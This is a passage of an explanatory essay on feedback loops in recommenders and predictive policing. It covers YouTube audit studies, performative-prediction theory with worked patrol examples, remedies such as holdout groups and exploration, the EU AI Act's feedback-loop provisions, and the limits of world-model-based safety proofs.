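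The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube radicalises people by showing them increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The sequence that became more extreme had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant one.

Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. That is far longer than the median of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in comparable persuasion studies, but very short compared with years of using YouTube. The experiments also left out most of the feedback loop. Recommendations depended on the last video but not on the participant's earlier viewing, and nobody retrained the system on what participants chose.

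### Bots with a real viewer's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots instead of human viewers to study YouTube's own recommender. They selected 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, mostly from the small minority who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each history, four bots with separate accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.

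Then the bots separated. One watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed the recommender: one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one a random suggestion from the homepage. The researchers attributed the difference between the real person's path and a rule-following bot's path to the person's own preference.

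On average, the bots that followed the recommender ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person did. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. An earlier audit, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found that suggestions became only slightly more extreme as its simulated viewers followed them. Both results count against the claim that YouTube steadily moves ordinary viewers towards extremism, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019, and nobody outside the company can now test the older version.

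The bot study is much weaker evidence about accumulated influence. The real viewers had been using YouTube for some time before the recorded history began, and its recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The study's design treats everything they then watched as their own preference, including any taste the recommender gave them earlier. All four bots also share the same past, so earlier influence on the account's profile cancels out, much as the effect of earlier patrols did in Los Angeles. The study also can't detect whether watching the videos changes a person's politics, because bots have no opinions to change.

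A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar for both groups of bots. The homepage changed more slowly. It still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90 centrist ones, and its suggestions stayed partisan for longer when the bot had started with 120 videos.

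So a platform's profile of a user can recover if the user starts watching something else. Follows on X, however, stay in place until the user removes them. The bots did months of viewing in two or three days, so a real account, where old videos have time to go stale, might recover at a different speed.

### Small effects over many sessions

There is a good case that fears of runaway preference change are overstated. Liu and colleagues tested recommendations more slanted than YouTube's and found little persuasion. They also cite an experiment on over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, which increased how much balanced news people watched without detectably changing their attitudes. On X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed did not change users' partisanship. In Google's ad experiments, users' behavior settled at a new level instead of continuing to drift.

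The main reply is that most of the YouTube evidence comes from brief exposure, and small effects can add up. Suppose each session moves a person's opinion by $d$, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. After many sessions the total approaches

$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

The experiments by Liu and colleagues were too small to reliably detect a shift of 0.01 per session on the 0-to-1 scale. Repeated shifts of that size would never add up to more than 0.02 if half of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, but would approach 0.2 if only 5% faded. Liu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after viewing, so their data put limits on $d$ but give no estimate of $r$. They acknowledge that months or years of exposure could still have the effects that critics describe, and that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group.

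The X experiment gives this reply some empirical support, because after seven weeks people's opinions had shifted and they had changed whom they followed. But it measured opinions only once after the switch, so it can't show whether the shift was still growing, had levelled off or would have faded. Even a lasting shift wouldn't necessarily be a runaway one, because in the formula the total grows without limit only if none of the shift fades between sessions or if each session has a bigger effect than the last.

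To measure slow changes in what users choose and believe, a platform could randomly assign new users to two recommenders for a year, then switch both groups to the same one and compare them. Google, which owns YouTube, has had this method for over a decade. Sigerson and colleagues mention a YouTube experiment lasting more than four months in which more varied homepage suggestions brought in more daily viewers, and the gain grew over time. This result is about how often people came back and doesn't show whether their tastes or opinions changed.

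## What a single validation can establish, and what has to continue after it

A test before deployment measures how well a model predicts cases that its use hasn't yet affected. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what can happen when using a model changes the cases and the operator keeps retraining. The framework uses $D(m)$, the distribution of cases that results from using model $m$. It covers both patrol maps and recommenders because it doesn't depend on why the data change.

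### Sensitivity, stable points and optimal points

Sensitivity measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive if any two models $m$ and $m'$ satisfy

$$W_1\big(D(m), D(m')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert m - m' \rVert$$

The left side is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The right side is $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the two models' parameters.

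Retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data that the current model produced:

$$m_{t+1} = \arg\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(m_t)}\,[\ell(z; m)]$$

A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged. An optimal point is a model with the lowest error on the data that it produces itself:

$$m_S = \arg\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(m_S)}\,[\ell(z; m)] \qquad\qquad m_O = \arg\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(m)}\,[\ell(z; m)]$$

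A stable model outperforms every rival when all are scored on the stable model's data, while an optimal model does so when each model is deployed and scored on its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

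### Retraining with an effect of 0.3

Suppose a police force sends patrols to an area in proportion to the number of drug offences it predicts there each week. Without these patrols, officers would record an average of 10 offences a week. Each predicted offence brings enough patrolling to discover another 0.3, so the average becomes 10 plus 0.3 times the prediction.

The first model learns from data gathered before any directed patrols and predicts 10. Officers then record 13, so the second model predicts 13, officers then record 13.9, and so on. For burglary, the effect might be minus 0.3, because patrols deter burglars. The table also includes an effect of 1.2.

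| Effect of each predicted offence | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 10 | 13 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| −0.3 | 10 | 7 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| +1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | No limit |

If the effect is $c$, the stable point is $10/(1-c)$. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so retraining converges if $c$ is between −1 and 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of example and the same limit. If $c$ is above 1, each extra predicted offence adds more than one recorded offence, and the predictions grow until the force has no more officers to send. If $c$ is below −1, the predictions overshoot. If $c$ is −1.2, for example, a prediction of 10 would prevent every burglary, the next model would predict zero, the patrols would stop, and the ten burglaries would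 return.

The theorem doesn't cover a list like PredPol's, with twenty boxes and a sharp cut-off. A tiny change in one score can move a whole patrol from one box to another, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the effect. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a similar jump, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. This example has no stable point, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

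Later work has found ways to reach stability without limiting the sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning algorithms reach it however the data react, provided that their average excess error over the best fixed model shrinks to zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes stable mixtures, in which the operator picks a model at random from a set. For example, if a burglary patrol keeps switching between two identical boxes, a mixture would mean choosing the box by coin toss.

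### A model that passes every test on its own data

In the drug example, the gap between the prediction and the record is 3 for the first model, 0.9 for the second, 0.27 for the third and 0.08 for the fourth. A force that repeated its accuracy test after each retraining would see the error shrink almost to zero. The error would stay there for as long as the force used the model, because a model at a stable point is by definition the best fit to the data it produces.

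A model whose predictions are confirmed can still be a poor choice. Suppose two identical boxes each have ten recorded drug offences a year, or fifteen with a full-time patrol. A model that predicts 15 for box A and 10 for box B sends the patrol to A, and officers record 15 and 10. A model that predicts the reverse sends the patrol to B, and its predictions match the records just as exactly. Both models are stable and make no errors, so no test on the data recorded under either model can reveal that the boxes are the same.

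A stable model may not even have the lowest error. In the drug example with the effect of 0.3, the stable and optimal points happen to coincide. They differ in Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, which can also describe clicks. Suppose 70% of one group of viewers would click on a video and 30% of another, and a higher prediction makes a click moderately more likely. The stable model predicts 75% for the first group, and 75% click. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% click. That prediction is too high, but the model's average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it has made the viewers more predictable.

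So the optimal point isn't necessarily a good target either. It minimises prediction error, and a platform can do that by pushing people towards certainty, as some of the simulated recommenders did.

Optimality is also much harder to check than stability. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is a property of one model, so its operator can check it using that model's data. To confirm that a model is optimal, the operator would have to know how every alternative would perform after deployment. Data from a single deployed model don't contain that information, however often the operator repeats the test.

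### What more data before deployment can't settle

If a developer knew the effect was exactly 0.3, they could calculate the figure of 14.3 in advance. Usually they can only guess at a range. If the effect is between 0.2 and 0.4, the stable prediction is between 12.5 and 16.7. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves a general version of this for classification. When the developer knows only a range for the effect's strength, part of the error grows with the width of that range, and no amount of data from before deployment removes it.

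A simulation can at least show which unknowns matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that simulates a system and its surroundings many times under different assumptions, then ranks the assumptions by their effect on long-term fairness. The paper applies the tool to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. The developer doesn't need an accurate model of the surroundings, because the aim is to learn what to measure after launch.

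A pilot can establish more because real people react to the model, but they may not react like everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a German employment service that might test a model in Bavaria before using it nationally. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and those people are more likely to get training. In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions more accurate in the pilot group but less accurate in the wider population. The guarantee on the model's national error gets looser as the service assigns more people to training, so the service can learn less from its pilot when the predictions have a larger effect on people's lives.

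In the standard framework, the data reach their new distribution before anyone retrains the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss versions in which only part of the population reacts in each period. Suppose that a prediction of 10 eventually raises the recorded average from 10 to 13, and that a tenth of the remaining effect appears each month. After one month the average is 10.3, so a check then would find only a tenth of the eventual effect. After a year the average is 12.2.

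### Estimating sensitivity after launch

The direct way to measure sensitivity is to change the predictions slightly and see how the data change. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that runs slightly altered versions of the deployed model and compares the resulting data to estimate how far a small change in today's model would move the next one. In the drug example, that number is 0.3.

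They tested it on a simulated lender whose predictions affect which borrowers apply. With strong feedback, the true number was 0.57, and the estimates were typically off by 0.03. The simulation also shows that a one-time analysis can be badly misleading. A standard 95% confidence interval, calculated once from the first deployment's data, contained the best model for those data in 95% of 10,000 runs, but it contained the stable point in only 4.4%. With mild feedback, it contained the stable point in 82%.

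The estimate describes the feedback only near the model in use, so it can miss a jump elsewhere, such as when a cell enters the top twenty. All the tests used simulated feedback, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data changed across a series of deployed models.

Small changes are safer but take a lot of data to detect. If a police force raised the prediction by one offence in some randomly chosen areas, recorded offences there would rise from 13 to 13.3 a week. With ordinary random variation, the force would need about 2,300 weekly counts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Raising the prediction by three would reduce that to about 260, but would send three times as much extra patrolling to areas that didn't warrant it.

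A developer could also assign predictions completely at random before training any model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number of cases needed. If the outcome has probability $\alpha_0$ after one prediction and $\alpha_1$ after the other, each group needs

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{s\,(2 - s)}{2\,(\alpha_0 - \alpha_1)^2}, \qquad s = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1$$

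For probabilities of 10% and 12%, the expected difference only just reaches significance with about 1,900 cases in each group, so a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it would require about twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". Their real data came from a Japanese fashion site that had randomised the position of recommended items on the page, and they used position as a stand-in for the prediction. In the men's section, position affected clicks, but the test detected this in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 impressions. The test also can't detect influence that builds up, because randomising each impression leaves both groups with the same past, as alternating days did in Los Angeles.

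### Five remedies compared

Fybish and Susnjak suggest matching the effort to how strongly the predictions change outcomes and how much harm that could do. A film site and a police force would need very different amounts of effort, but both have the same basic options.

| Remedy | What it provides | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring silent tests | Current forecasting skill | Nobody acts on the forecasts during the test | Earlier actions still affect the records |
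| Exploration with recorded propensities | Data on neglected places or items | Wasted patrols or poor recommendations | Can't undo changes in people |
| Long-lived holdout groups | The accumulated effect of the system | Some people stay on an older system for a year or more | Influence leaks between groups |
| Outside measures | A check that doesn't depend on the system | Expensive surveys | Too coarse for single blocks or users |
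| Limits on how fast allocation shifts | Time to notice a problem | Slower response to real changes | A runaway loop continues, only more slowly |

Silent tests are easy before launch, but once a system is in use, running one requires people to stop acting on its predictions. A police force could hide its map from officers for a random tenth of shifts, but, as in Southwest Los Angeles, it could take years to collect enough crimes to detect a fall in accuracy. The forecasts for those shifts would also still draw on a year of records from patrolled days. Training and scoring a second model only on incidents from silent shifts would remove the immediate effect of patrols, but not a slow change in how willing residents are to call the police.

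Recommenders lose the least from exploration. If a site fills 1% of its slots at random, and random items get clicks 2% of the time instead of 10%, it loses 0.8% of its clicks. Every item then has a known chance of appearing, so the site can use inverse-propensity weighting. Schnabel and colleagues showed in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) that the same weights can correct both the training of a recommender and the test of its accuracy. To check this, they asked 290 people to rate 24 coats they chose themselves and 16 chosen at random. The ratings of the random coats provided a test set that people's own choices hadn't distorted.

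Exploration corrects for the system's selection of what to observe. It can't recover what people would have liked without the system, because two years of watching recommended thrillers can affect how a viewer responds to a randomly chosen documentary. Exploration also has to continue, because each new model can change how people respond. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a model's training data don't reflect its true performance after deployment.

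Holdout groups are the best way to measure slow change in people, and Google's comparison of new and long-term users is the example to follow. Holdout groups have to start early, because a platform can't create an unexposed group after everyone has used the system for years. The recommender serving the group also needs to be trained only on that group's data, or the new system will influence it through other people's clicks. Few police forces have enough districts to set up a holdout group.

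What the operator measures matters as much as the design. Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies with repeated retraining or live users, and over half of them measured only performance, such as clicks. An operator who counted only clicks in a year-long holdout could miss a loop that narrowed people's choices while keeping them engaged. When officials act on the predictions, how the trial is run also affects their behaviour. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from an experiment with judges to show how design choices can change the judges' responses and bias the measured effect.

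Victim surveys don't depend on patrols, but they are imprecise. If Bogotá's survey of 10,000 people sampled each district equally, it would reach about 530 people per district. An estimate that 13% of residents were victims would then have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Only about 70 of the 530 would be victims, so an estimate that 28% of victims reported the crime would have a margin of about 11 points. The survey could show that a whole district was badly underpatrolled, but not which blocks were. It also couldn't measure drug possession, which has no victim to interview.

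Outside data can help stabilise a loop as well as check it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites research in which adding fresh or accumulated real data stabilised models that were learning from their own output.

Limiting how fast allocation can change works well against overshooting. With the burglary effect of −1.2, predictions swing between 10 and 0 under full retraining. If the force moves only halfway towards each new estimate, its predictions drop from 10 to 5 and then settle at about 4.5. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) explains that a model can't reach a stable point unless its updates are deployed, but that deploying them too eagerly can shift the data so much that the model never settles.

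The same limit only delays the damage from a runaway loop. With an effect of +1.2, ten rounds of full retraining take the prediction from 10 to about 320. If the force moves only a tenth of the way to the new prediction each round, the prediction reaches 23 but is still climbing. The delay is useful if someone is running one of the other checks, but it also makes a neighbourhood with a real surge in burglaries wait longer for help.

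### Who pays for random patrols

A bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a viewer's time, but a random patrol can lead to the stop or arrest of someone whom neither a forecast nor a complaint had singled out. Chalfin and colleagues found that adding officers in US cities led to more low-level arrests, and that arrests for liquor and drug offences rose more for Black people. Allocating patrols randomly won't make the resulting arrests fair if officers treat people differently in the places they patrol.

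Residents of the usual hot spots also lose some police protection. If a district moved two boxes to random places on every day shift for a year, it would move 730 box-shifts of patrol. At Jabri's estimate of 2.9 serious crimes prevented per 1,000 box-shifts, the usual hot spots would have about two more serious crimes that year, though the estimate is uncertain and the number could be anywhere from almost none to four. Patrols in the random boxes would prevent some crimes too, but probably fewer.

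Without random patrols, the burden of gathering data stays with the neighbourhoods that police already patrol, where most incidents are discovered and residents live with the stops that produce them. Random patrols would spread that burden more evenly, but the people newly subjected to them would get little direct benefit and, unlike users of a website, couldn't opt out. A force could reduce the harm by telling officers on random patrols to record minor offences without making arrests. It could also use surveys for offences that have victims, and keep random patrols for questions that surveys can't answer.

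### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that they still comply with the Act. But police forces don't have to give providers their sensitive operational data. That could include records of where officers patrolled, which a provider would need to detect a feedback loop.

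The EU AI Act still relies partly on one-time validation. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before sale, and again after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, Article 43(4) doesn't count changes as substantial when the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start. A model could therefore retrain for years under its original assessment, and monitoring would be the only required check for a feedback loop during that time.

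Article 5 bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Chicago's automated scores come close to what it bans, although a police force could argue that its officers made the real assessment. Predicting who will become a victim is not banned, but it counts as high-risk when police do it.

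European Commission guidelines published in February 2025 treat place-based forecasting, including ordinary crime maps, as generally outside the ban because it doesn't assess individuals. The Act's list of high-risk policing uses also concerns individuals, so PredPol-style maps probably aren't covered by Articles 15 and 72 either. Film recommenders aren't on the high-risk list. Article 15's rule on feedback loops therefore largely excludes the two kinds of system in which those loops have been studied most.

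The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for policing and the other listed uses. On that timetable, suppliers of police systems don't yet have to comply with Article 15(4) or Article 72.

### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

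Some researchers hope to give AI systems stronger assurances than tests can provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe an approach that combines a world model of how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification of what must or must not happen, and a verifier that produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee depends on the world model, so it covers a deployed system only if that model includes the system's own effect on the world.

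Suppose a verifier proves that a patrol program will never predict more than 12 drug offences a week in an area where officers would record 10 without directed patrols. If the world model leaves out the effect of patrols on the records, the proof is easy, because the prediction stays at 10. If the real effect is 0.3, the prediction reaches 13 at the first retraining. The proof is still valid for the world model, which assumes that patrols don't discover any offences.

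*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates this problem. It requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. In the patrol example, a cautious developer might allow for any effect between −0.5 and 0.5. The long-run prediction could then be from 6.7 to 20, so the developer could guarantee a limit of 20 but not one of 12. If the range included 1, the developer could not guarantee any limit.

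To prove the limit of 12, the developer would have to show that the effect is below about 0.17. Because the effect depends on officers and residents, only some form of deployment can measure it, and it may change when the police adopt new tactics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining and verifying their world models while they operate, to detect and correct deviations. For a patrol program, that would work only if the police deliberately varied the patrols while collecting the new data. Otherwise the world model could also settle at a stable point, where its prediction of 14.3 matches the records every week.
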